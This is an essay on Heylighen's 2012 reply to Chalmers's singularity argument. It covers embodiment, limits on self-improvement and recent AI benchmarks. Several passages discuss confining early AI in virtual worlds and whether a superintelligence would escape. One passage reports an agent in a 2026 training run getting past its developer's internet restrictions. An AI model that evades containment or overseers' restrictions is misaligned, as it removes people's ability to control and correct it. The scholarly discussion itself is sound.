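# Heylighen's 2012 Reply to Chalmers on the Singularity

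## Chalmers's argument and the AI in a virtual world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines as intelligent as people would probably lead to machines far more intelligent than people. This rise, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, is usually called the Singularity, or the intelligence explosion. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies), replied in *A brain in a vat cannot break out* (2012) that a self-improving program shut off from the world could not become far more intelligent than people. He argued that intelligence comes from a dense exchange with the world through senses and muscles. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

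Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, was best known for his work on consciousness. He spoke about the singularity at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and developed the material into a long article, *The Singularity* (2010), for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. According to the *Introduction* (2012) by Uziel Awret, the guest editor, the plan for a symposium on the article dates from a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson. The commentaries filled two special issues in 2012, with Heylighen's in the first. In the second, Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* answered 26 contributions from philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, an economist, a psychiatrist and others.

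The publisher lists Heylighen's article as *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), while the pre-published manuscript found online adds the subtitle "why the singularity must be extended, embedded and embodied". The word "distributed" comes from the abstract, where Heylighen uses it to describe his conclusion about how superhuman intelligence could arise.

### The three premises

The core idea is decades older than either article. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Chalmers wanted to put this in a form that would oblige an opponent to say which step fails. He began with three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent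 human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are then:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Together they imply that AI++ will exist before too long. The timescales are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most enthusiasts expected. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

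Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, or a decision not to create them. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a Singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to produce it faster.

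The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which are easily improved ways of making an intelligent system. Biological reproduction is not obviously one of them. Neither is brain emulation, because past a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising. If either produced AI, a better algorithm or a longer run would probably produce AI+.

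The third premise makes Good's reasoning explicit. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. If each system AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough generations will produce AI++. Whether each system can do this depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

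### Intelligence and its surroundings

Heylighen starts from situated and embodied cognition, the view that intelligence consists in, or depends on, a body's continuous interaction with its surroundings. For example, when someone crossing a dark room touches the edge of a table, they turn, and the turn determines what their hand will meet next. Very little of this is planned in advance, and little of the skill would remain without the hand and the table. The adjectives in the manuscript's subtitle belong to this family of ideas. "Embodied" refers to the role of the body, "embedded" to the role of the surroundings, and "extended" to the notebooks and instruments that people think with.

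The brain in a vat is the opposite picture. In this puzzle, a brain floats in nutrient fluid while a computer sends it the signals a body would have sent, and the question is how anyone could tell that they are not such a brain. Heylighen borrows the image for an AI cut off from the world, which he claims would never become intelligent in the first place.

Heylighen thinks Chalmers missed this because his analysis assumes a reductionism "veering towards dualism". Reductionism here means looking for intelligence only in the workings of the brain or the program. Dualism is the doctrine that mind and matter are distinct, and Heylighen suspects that a mind that can be separated from its body and surroundings begins to resemble a soul.

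Most of this is wrong as a description of the 2010 article. Chalmers discussed an earlier critic of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replied that the argument does not require an AI to be a classical computational system, or a computational system of any kind, because if brains use some other mechanism, people can try to build that. For the purposes of the argument, he also defined intelligence by behaviour, measured by a system's physical outputs, so a robot can meet the definition as easily as a program without a body.

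Chalmers is a property dualist, but his dualism concerns consciousness rather than intelligence. He holds that conscious experience involves facts beyond the physical ones. In the same article, he says that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might be enough to tell whether it is intelligent, but would leave open whether it is conscious. He saw little evidence for the stronger, Cartesian kind of dualism, in which something nonphysical helps to drive the brain. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett read the article as fundamentally about consciousness, Chalmers answered that his views on that subject play only a marginal role in it.

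The charge has more force against the emulation argument, which claims that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be AI. Awret reads Heylighen as apparently rejecting the first two claims, but the third looks like the better target. Chalmers supports it by saying that an emulated brain would reproduce roughly human behaviour, but a brain cannot behave without sense organs, a body to move, and an environment to move it in. A believer in embodied cognition can therefore accept the first two claims and still deny that an emulated brain alone would be intelligent.

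The problem of the missing body matters more than it did in 2010, because Chalmers's reply relies mainly on emulation to support the first premise. He gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role after other commentators raised doubts about it. His solution to the missing body is to build one or to simulate the surroundings along with the brain.

### What the virtual world is for

Heylighen's harshest criticism is of the idea of an AI in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer. He thinks Chalmers expects superintelligence to arise there, and he calls this vision "intrinsically absurd".

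Chalmers introduces the virtual world in a part of his article about safety, well after he has completed his argument for a Singularity. He worries that AI systems with physical bodies could compete with people for space and energy, or harm them. So he recommends creating the first AI and AI+ systems in simulated environments, where people can study them before deciding whether to give them access to the outside. He describes an ideal version, the "leakproof singularity", from which nothing escapes, but quickly rejects it as impossible or at least pointless, because an AI that had no effect on anyone would be useless and merely observing the simulation lets information out. He still recommends simulation as a precaution for the early stages.

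Chalmers also thinks an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world may be limited, at least in the near future. A simulated system can run no faster than the underlying computer allows, and simulating something like an entire physical world, down to the microphysics of the brains in it, would take enormous processing power. Ordinary virtual worlds need less processing power because they use a simple physics for the environment and a separate process for each agent. But agents in such a world would have trouble improving themselves, because the processes that run them are not part of the world they inhabit. Chalmers remarks that if they examined their bodies, they would presumably find no brains and would probably become Cartesian dualists. This is the only place where his virtual-world proposal involves dualism, and it is a belief he attributes to the AIs. He thinks a limited explosion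 may be no bad thing. If the systems turn out well, people can let them communicate a little, and later connect them to bodies in the physical world and give them access to their own code.

None of Chalmers's three premises depends on the virtual worlds, and neither do his arguments from emulation, evolution, extendible methods and proportionality. Some of the routes he lists even require an environment. He describes machine learning as exposing a learning algorithm to the right sort of environment. One of his paths to AI+ is to place a human brain in an ever more sophisticated environment to produce an "extended mind", an idea he had put forward with the philosopher Andy Clark in 1998. Awret noticed how close this is to Heylighen's own scenario.

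Heylighen's reading does have some basis in Chalmers's text. At one point Chalmers says that, in principle, systems in a virtual world might go through many cycles of improvement and reach AI++ there. Taken alone, that sentence describes exactly what Heylighen attacks, but Chalmers spends the following pages explaining why it probably would not happen that way.

Chalmers's virtual agents have bodies, can move freely in their own world and can act on what they find there, which already separates them from a brain in a vat as Heylighen uses the image. Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), writing about consciousness in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that a vat good enough to keep a brain working normally would have to do so much of what a body does that it would amount to a substitute body. The supposed brain in a vat would then be an embodied agent. This helps Heylighen, since it makes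 the brain inseparable from some sort of body. It also gives Chalmers a reply, because a sufficiently rich simulation might not be a vat. A supporter of Heylighen can still reasonably deny that a simulated body is the right sort.

Heylighen's better point is that the simulation would not be rich enough. As Awret summarises him, confinement would greatly diminish an AI's capacity, and no simulation could reproduce senses that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have refined. Chalmers's safety advice makes this worse, because he wants people to withhold information about themselves from a confined system, and one of his closing maxims is "Minimize input". If intelligence grows out of high-bandwidth contact with a complicated world, every step that makes the confinement safer also makes the AI less capable. Chalmers could accept that, and to some extent he does, since he wants early systems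 that people can examine without worrying about an explosion. But he attributes the limit to computing power, which gets cheaper. Heylighen thinks the cause is the AI's limited surroundings, which faster hardware would not fix unless someone used it to build a much richer world.

Chalmers and Heylighen also seem to disagree about escape, but their claims are compatible. Chalmers holds that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would, while Heylighen holds that a brain in a vat cannot break out. Chalmers is talking about a system that is already superintelligent, and Heylighen denies that a closed system could become superintelligent. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of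 top AI models* (2026).

### Was Heylighen engaging the argument?

In his reply Chalmers sorted the commentators by their attitude to the Singularity. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour, eleven or so as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholehearted sceptics. This tally of 25 leaves out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Chalmers said that Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky engaged his arguments in detail. He said the other four, Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Chris Nunn and Heylighen, expressed their scepticism "without really engaging these arguments".

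The verdict on Heylighen is partly deserved by the standard Chalmers had set. Chalmers laid out premises so that a critic could name the one to reject. Heylighen instead criticizes a picture of the mind that he believes lies behind them. Even Awret, who had every reason to describe Heylighen's position accurately, wrote only that he "seems" to reject two steps of the emulation argument. Heylighen's objection to the virtual world fails if it is read as an objection to the premises.

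But it is too harsh on the article as a whole. The objection about bodies bears on the first premise, through the claim that an emulated brain would be AI. A paragraph later, Chalmers himself mentions Heylighen's "intriguing point" that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it converges. That is a direct challenge to the third premise, whether or not Heylighen labelled it as one. Chalmers also regretted that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, but Heylighen at least came near it by arguing that self-improvement in a closed system levels off.

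## Cyc, Watson and early robots: does intelligence need a body?

Heylighen begins his case for the body by arguing that animals evolved nervous systems to control their movements, so that they could find food and escape predators. Abstract thought came very late and uses the same nervous system. If this is right, building a reasoning program first and adding senses and limbs afterwards is the wrong order.

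He then defines a problem as a felt difference between the situation someone is in and the one they want. A hungry animal has a problem because it lacks food and feels the lack. This is a standard idea in cybernetics. The usual example is a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a set temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. A living body makes many such comparisons at once, but a program without a body makes none on its own behalf, so somebody else has to decide what its problems are.

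A body also supplies feedback. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses will see the error and correct it. Heylighen argues that without this kind of correction, thought stops matching reality. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many places, and a system that never acts on its conclusions cannot discover which are false.

The evolutionary part of this argument is weak on its own, because an organ's original use does not limit its later uses. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. The definition of a problem depends heavily on the word "felt". A chess program can compare the position on the board with a winning one, and it plays very well whether or not it feels anything. The point about feedback is much harder to answer, but it is less about bodies, because a thinker needs some way to learn that it was wrong and a body is one way to do that.

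### The three machines

Heylighen supports the argument with three machines. One is Cyc, which the AI researcher Doug Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff manually encoded, in a formal language, facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. When Heylighen wrote, they had been doing this for more than 25 years, and Cyc was nowhere near human intelligence. Heylighen's theory gives a reason to expect this. People learn most of what they know about cups and doorways by handling cups and walking through doorways, and they rarely put it into words.

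Watson was a more awkward example for Heylighen's argument because it had just succeeded. In February 2011, this IBM system beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and allusions. Heylighen replied that Watson relied on knowledge written down by people, who had already done the work of finding out what the world is like. He also pointed out that Watson only responded to questions and had no problems of its own to solve.

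The robots of the time did have bodies, but Heylighen judged that they reached at best the level of a primitive insect. He blamed the difficulty of building sensors and effectors (the parts that act on a machine's surroundings, such as motors and grippers). Unlike software, which can be copied in seconds, every robotic hand has to be manufactured and eventually wears out.

Chalmers recalls in his reply that he argued for an intelligence explosion on the Australian television programme *Lateline* in 1996, in a discussion with Lenat and with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for his insect-like walking machines.

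### "AI can simply build them in"

Chalmers answers Heylighen together with two other sceptics, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. As he reads them, all three suggest that intelligence is more than information-processing, and each fears that AI will lack a crucial ingredient: understanding for Greenfield, embodiment for Heylighen and culture for Nunn.

He replies that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information-processing. A reader who thinks intelligence is understanding can substitute that word and run the argument again. Emulation and evolution still give reasons to expect AI with human-level understanding, and extendible methods give a reason to expect AI that understands more than people do. Systems with more understanding should still be able to create systems that understand even more.

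Chalmers says that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". He thinks his argument applies just as well to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, people could emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power but otherwise change nothing. He gives much the same answer to Heylighen's worry about values, saying that the worry applies only to an AI without a rich environment.

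This is a good answer to the claim that AI is impossible because it has no body, since the first premise leaves open what the AI will be attached to. But "simply" understates the difficulty. Nobody in 2012 could build a body as capable as a human one, and Heylighen had offered an explanation for this. Simulating the surroundings is no easier. A simulated cup has to slip when the simulated hand grips it badly, and a simulated culture needs other people, who would presumably have to be emulated too.

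Chalmers does allow time for engineering a body. Replying to another sceptic, Arkady Plotnitsky, who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate, he guesses that people will be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever structure remains, and then adds, "Throw in another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". These estimates, which he admits are seat-of-the-pants, give a date of around 2300, still within his timescale of centuries. So if Heylighen's objection is only that engineering a body is the slow part, it doesn't refute the first premise, because the poor state of robots in 2012 is hardly enough to show that good ones were more than 300 years away.

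I think the objection is stronger against the later steps of Chalmers's argument, where "soon after" means within decades. If every generation of AI needed better senses and limbs than the last, plus some years of using them, factories would have to make each new body. The AI would then have to learn at the speed of physical events, such as a cup falling, which greater intelligence doesn't speed up. A simulated world could run faster, but it would help only if it were rich enough to learn from, and Heylighen denies that it would be.

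### Thinking without senses

The thesis that intelligence is impossible without a body differs from the thesis that a body is the practical way to get it. Chalmers later argued at length against the first in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. The published version, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), responds to critics who held that language models cannot think because nothing connects their words to the world.

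Chalmers's main thought experiment is the "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. An earlier version is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and is still aware that he exists. Chalmers prefers the example of an AI with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

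Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. Discovering that thinking has a hidden nature that ties it to the senses would defeat it, so he looks for such a tie in several theories of mind. The strong embodied thesis is that all thinking consists partly in bodily processes. He finds the weak version, that some thinking does, much more plausible. He also finds it much more plausible that some thinking involves motor action than that all of it does. Arithmetic may require mental acts, he says, but it is hard to see why it should require the ability to move. His work with Andy Clark on the extended mind doesn't support the view that thinking needs a body either, because they argue by comparing tools such as notebooks with processes inside the head, which assumes that some thinking happens without tools.

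Chalmers calls these arguments "far from conclusive", and they depend on how much one trusts that what is conceivable is possible. It is easy to imagine a mind that already has the concept of a prime number, but harder to imagine how it acquired that concept. Chalmers also thinks that a human with no working senses from birth would very probably never learn to think. That is close to what Heylighen needs for the practical thesis, and the possibility of a pure thinker barely counts against that thesis.

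The pure thinker would also be limited. It could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or what it is to dance. It would have a mathematical idea of space, but arguably not the ordinary one. It could think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits some abstract description. Chalmers's 2010 definition of intelligence is behavioural, so under it a being with no outputs would have no intelligence to measure.

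He therefore adds a "pure thinker/talker", which can also read and write. Language removes many of the limits. For example, a being that reads enough sentences about Obama can think about him, because other people's use of the name connects it to the man. Its sensory concepts would remain incomplete, like those of someone who has learned about colour only from books.

### Common sense from text

Large language models, which learn mainly from huge amounts of human writing, have since done much of what Lenat wanted from Cyc. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, has over 200 written questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench team used to report that this beat every model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has now crossed out that claim. Heylighen was right to doubt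 that people could enter common sense by hand, but the solution turned out to be far more text and a program that learns from it, with no body involved.

Models can also now do much more than answer quiz questions, as Watson did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's original plot, this "time horizon" doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

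The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An hour is also not a uniform unit of difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times too long compared with figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times too long compared with those from inside Google.

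Even a much shorter horizon would seriously challenge the view that a system without a body cannot get beyond stored knowledge. A long programming task involves writing code, running it, seeing it fail and trying something else. But Heylighen's other complaint about Watson still applies in part, because METR's staff, rather than the models, choose the tasks.

### Seeing and handling

The evidence supports Heylighen more on tasks that involve looking at things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The researchers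 built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it is not a fair sample of easy tasks.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, of what people infer from a scene at a glance. It put 522 questions about pictures and video clips to people and to 25 models, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Only 5% of the failures came from faulty reasoning. Most came from misperceiving something visible or failing to infer something hidden. On questions about what someone could do with an object or whether they could reach it, most of the models' errors were about size and fit, as one would expect of systems that have never had to move a body through space.

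There are reasons to be careful with that explanation. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% on the same test, so the company closed a good part of the gap without giving its model a body. GPT-6 Astra also did better than people on the spatial questions in *FlowBench* (2026). On questions about relative position, it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions about whether things were within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Poor vision may be a fault in training that companies can fix.

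Robots have advanced beyond the level of primitive insects. In 2025 a wheeled, two-armed robot from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. Its control system started as a model of images and text. Chalmers mentions similar research, in which brief training adapted a language model's learning from text so that it could be used to control a body. Language came before the body in these systems, the reverse of the order Heylighen's evolutionary account would suggest. He was more accurate about the engineering. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it could not yet do alone.

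### Borrowed experience

Heylighen's remark that Watson relied on what people had written suggests a way to rescue his theory. Those people had bodies, and they wrote about some of their physical experiences, such as burning their fingers or misjudging gaps. A model that learns from their writing might have a kind of indirect embodiment.

Chalmers accepts something like this. He says text about the senses gives a language model "an indirect sort of sensory grounding", and he cites studies in which models that had learned about colours only from text arranged them in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images. He also notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on standardized exams with and without training on images. If borrowed experience counts, Heylighen's objection to Watson is much weaker, because relying on human writing would then put a system in touch with the world.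 Otherwise, Heylighen has to explain how models without bodies acquired so much common sense.

Text gives language models only part of what people learn through their bodies. People seldom write down what they know from handling things, which was a difficulty for Cyc and may be part of the reason that models misjudge size and fit. Text also contains only other people's corrections, so a model can't learn from it that a plan it has just made has failed.

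Developers have found a substitute for the body in tasks that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Failing a test gives the model much the same feedback as a person gets from reaching for a cup and missing. This training has taken models beyond anything in the writing they learned from. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

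Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may only be a lag, but it is roughly the pattern we would expect from Heylighen's point about feedback, except that the feedback can come from a proof checker or a test suite as well as from a body.

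## Supercompilers and artificial life: does self-improvement level off?

A proof checker or a test suite is still outside the model. Heylighen also considers a program that has only itself to work on. He accepts that it could repeatedly improve its own code, but he expects each round to bring a smaller gain than the last, until the improvement stops.

Chalmers's intelligence explosion is an example of positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Similarly, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again. The resulting howl soon stops getting louder because the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

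Heylighen's mathematical example is taking the square root repeatedly. Starting from 100, this gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and the numbers continue to fall towards 1. The square root of 1 is 1, so it is a fixed point. It is also an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many starting points. Starting from 0.01, the numbers rise through 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56 towards 1. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is not an attractor, because any number slightly above it moves away.

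However, not every repeated operation levels off as taking square roots does. Squaring also leaves 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1. Heylighen still has to show that self-improvement is more like taking roots than like squaring, and he relies on two cases from computing.

### The supercompiler

Turchin's *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986) describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. The supercompiler traces a program's run with the input left unknown, and branches wherever the next step depends on the input. The branches would usually go on forever, so the supercompiler loops back when a situation matches or closely resembles an earlier one. It then writes a new program from the resulting finite diagram.

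One of Turchin's example programs goes through a string of letters and changes every A to B, then goes through it again and changes every B to C. This takes 2n steps for a string of n letters. The supercompiled version changes both A and B to C in a single pass of n steps. Supercompiling it again would achieve very little, because no second pass is left to remove.

Heylighen imagines a supercompiler working on its own code. The first round multiplies its speed by 2, the second by 1.3, and the third by 1.1. Together, these rounds make it about 2.9 times as fast. If each speed-up were exactly the square root of the one before, an endless series of rounds would make it 4 times as fast.

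The figures look like illustrations rather than measurements. They do not appear in Turchin's paper, which reports that a small program for computing factorials ran about 40 times faster after supercompilation than it had through an interpreter. Turchin could not report a series of self-applications because his supercompiler was too big and slow to process itself as a whole. He compared the problem to building a flying machine, where a more powerful engine is also heavier. Ten years later, *A Self-Applicable Supercompiler* (Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin, 1996) presented a version meant to overcome this problem.

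A specializer applied to itself is a better example of what Heylighen had in mind. A specializer, a simpler relative of the supercompiler, takes a program and part of its input and produces a faster program for that input. When it is given its own code as both the program and the input, it produces a program that generates compilers. Given the specializer's code, this generator produces an exact copy of itself, and further rounds change nothing. Glück (2009), in *Is there a fourth Futamura projection?*, traces this observation to Yoshihiko Futamura.

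But both kinds of program have to preserve what the original program computes. A supercompiler that has processed itself will find the same improvements as before, only faster, so there is little reason to expect the next round to improve it much. Chalmers's argument is about systems that become better designers, and he doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

Turchin separated a supercompiler's core, which guarantees that the new program is equivalent to the old one, from its strategy, which determines when to loop back and what to treat as similar. He expected supercompilers to become more skilful through more sophisticated strategies, while the core stayed the same. But self-application doesn't change the strategy's choices, so someone else has to improve them. This gives Heylighen a reason to doubt that a supercompiler could undergo an intelligence explosion, but it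 doesn't apply to every self-improving program.

### When shrinking gains add up

Even if the gains shrink with every round, the level may still rise without limit. The table shows three patterns, with the starting level set at 1.

| Gain at each step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 49 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.59 | 107 | None |
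| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |
| 100%, 50%, 33%, 25%, ... | 2 | 4 | 11 | 50 | None |

A constant gain of 10% produces a hundredfold increase in 49 steps. When each gain is half the previous one, the level never gets much above 1.21. In the last row the gains also shrink towards zero, but the level after n steps is n + 1, which grows without limit. Each step adds as much as the system had at the start, so the percentage falls only because the system has grown.

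Shrinking gains lead to a ceiling only if they add up to a finite total. Fractional gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, so improvement that follows this pattern has a ceiling. There is no ceiling if the gains follow the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum eventually passes any number. Heylighen's figures of 2, 1.3 and 1.1 were not measured, and even measured figures would be too few to show which kind of series they belong to.

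The time each step takes also matters. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the machines' thinking, the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Without physical limits, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the contrasting example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but which nobody would call a wealth explosion. At 1% per generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence would take 463 generations.

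### The minimum step

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made a similar objection in the same symposium. He pointed out in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because each system must surpass its creator by at least the minimum step δ.

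This is correct, but Chalmers acknowledges that a critic can instead deny that the next system in the series will exist. He needs the proportionality thesis to show that it will.

How one measures δ also matters. The series of 100%, 50% and 33% gains meets the requirement if δ is a fixed amount, since every step adds the same amount, but not if δ is a fixed ratio. Chalmers suggests using a ratio and setting superintelligence at some multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. He admits that his argument would almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one, and asks for a measure that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence. Such a measure would be hard to devise, because we can't tell from our ordinary idea when one mind is 10% more intelligent than another.

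Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. By a structural obstacle he means a reason why an ability might fail to amplify itself. For example, intelligence might increase by 10% in one generation, then by only 5% and 2.5% in the next two. But he thinks a 10% increase would more likely lead to breakthroughs that bring more than 10% in the next generation. He compares the mathematician Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference between them as designers was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

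One comparison is limited evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, his main complaint is that Chalmers shows the proportionality thesis holding only at some points in time, when it would have to hold at all of them. That demands too much, since Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until AI++ arrives, which would take 49 steps of 10% each. But we can still infer little about the later steps from evidence in the human range. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design, although Chalmers lists the possibility that the two don't go together.

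Chalmers mentions a parody that illustrates the difficulty. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested defining a "superteacher" as someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts this would happen, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and brain capacity probably sets a limit. A defender of the Singularity can reply that AI designers may replace the brain as well as train it, but would still have to show that improvement does not level off.

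Part of Chalmers's answer is "hill-leaping", in which a designer can recognize a promising design some way off and go straight to it. A hill-climber accepts only small upward steps, and may get stuck on a low hill when there are higher ones in the distance. The supercompiler resembles a climber who isn't allowed to leave the hill, since every version must compute the same thing.

Chalmers also thinks that speed and numbers might be almost enough without cleverer designs. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this being would have to think at least 160 million times as fast as the physicists. Even at that speed, it would have had to wait for factories to enrich the uranium.

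Heylighen allows that the gains might carry a program to AI+ or even AI++ before they stop. This concession largely defeats the fixed-point argument as an objection to Chalmers, whose conclusion requires only that AI++ exist. Heylighen therefore needs a reason to think the fixed point is low, and his general reason is that a closed system runs out of new things to learn.

### Artificial life

Heylighen's other case, artificial life, bears more directly on whether self-improvement levels off. Researchers simulate populations of creatures or molecules that vary, combine and compete. Heylighen observes that complexity in these simulations soon stagnates, and cites Steen Rasmussen and colleagues (2001).

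In their narrower study, Rasmussen and colleagues simulated particles in water, some attracted to water and others repelled by it. The particles joined into chains, and the chains clustered into micelles, small clumps with the water-repelling parts inside. Rasmussen and colleagues argued that building higher levels of structure would require more complicated particles, but left open the possibility that particles above some threshold of complexity might build any number of levels.

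Gross and McMullin (2002), in *Is It the Right Ansatz?*, produced similar micelles with simpler particles. Each particle stored only its type and what it was bonded to, while the original particles stored seven kinds of information. They also made the particles cluster before most of the chains had formed, and argued that the micelles were therefore only a second level of structure. Dorin and McCormack (2002), in *Self-Assembling Dynamical Hierarchies*, presented a model with infinitely many levels but called it trivial, so the number of levels seems a poor measure of a simulation's progress.

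Later work supports the broader observation. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual course as a burst of adaptation, after which the population settles on a local optimum. Natural evolution, by contrast, has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

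Some systems may not level off. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) offers minimal models for the growth of complexity through evolution. The original Hash Chemistry uses a hash function, which turns data into an arbitrary-looking number, to assign a fitness to groups of particles of any size, so there is always a larger group to try. But a group that scores well on an arbitrary number hasn't become good at anything, so this growth could continue forever without producing intelligence. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that neither an infinite choice of actions nor unlimited rewards is enough to make learning open-ended.

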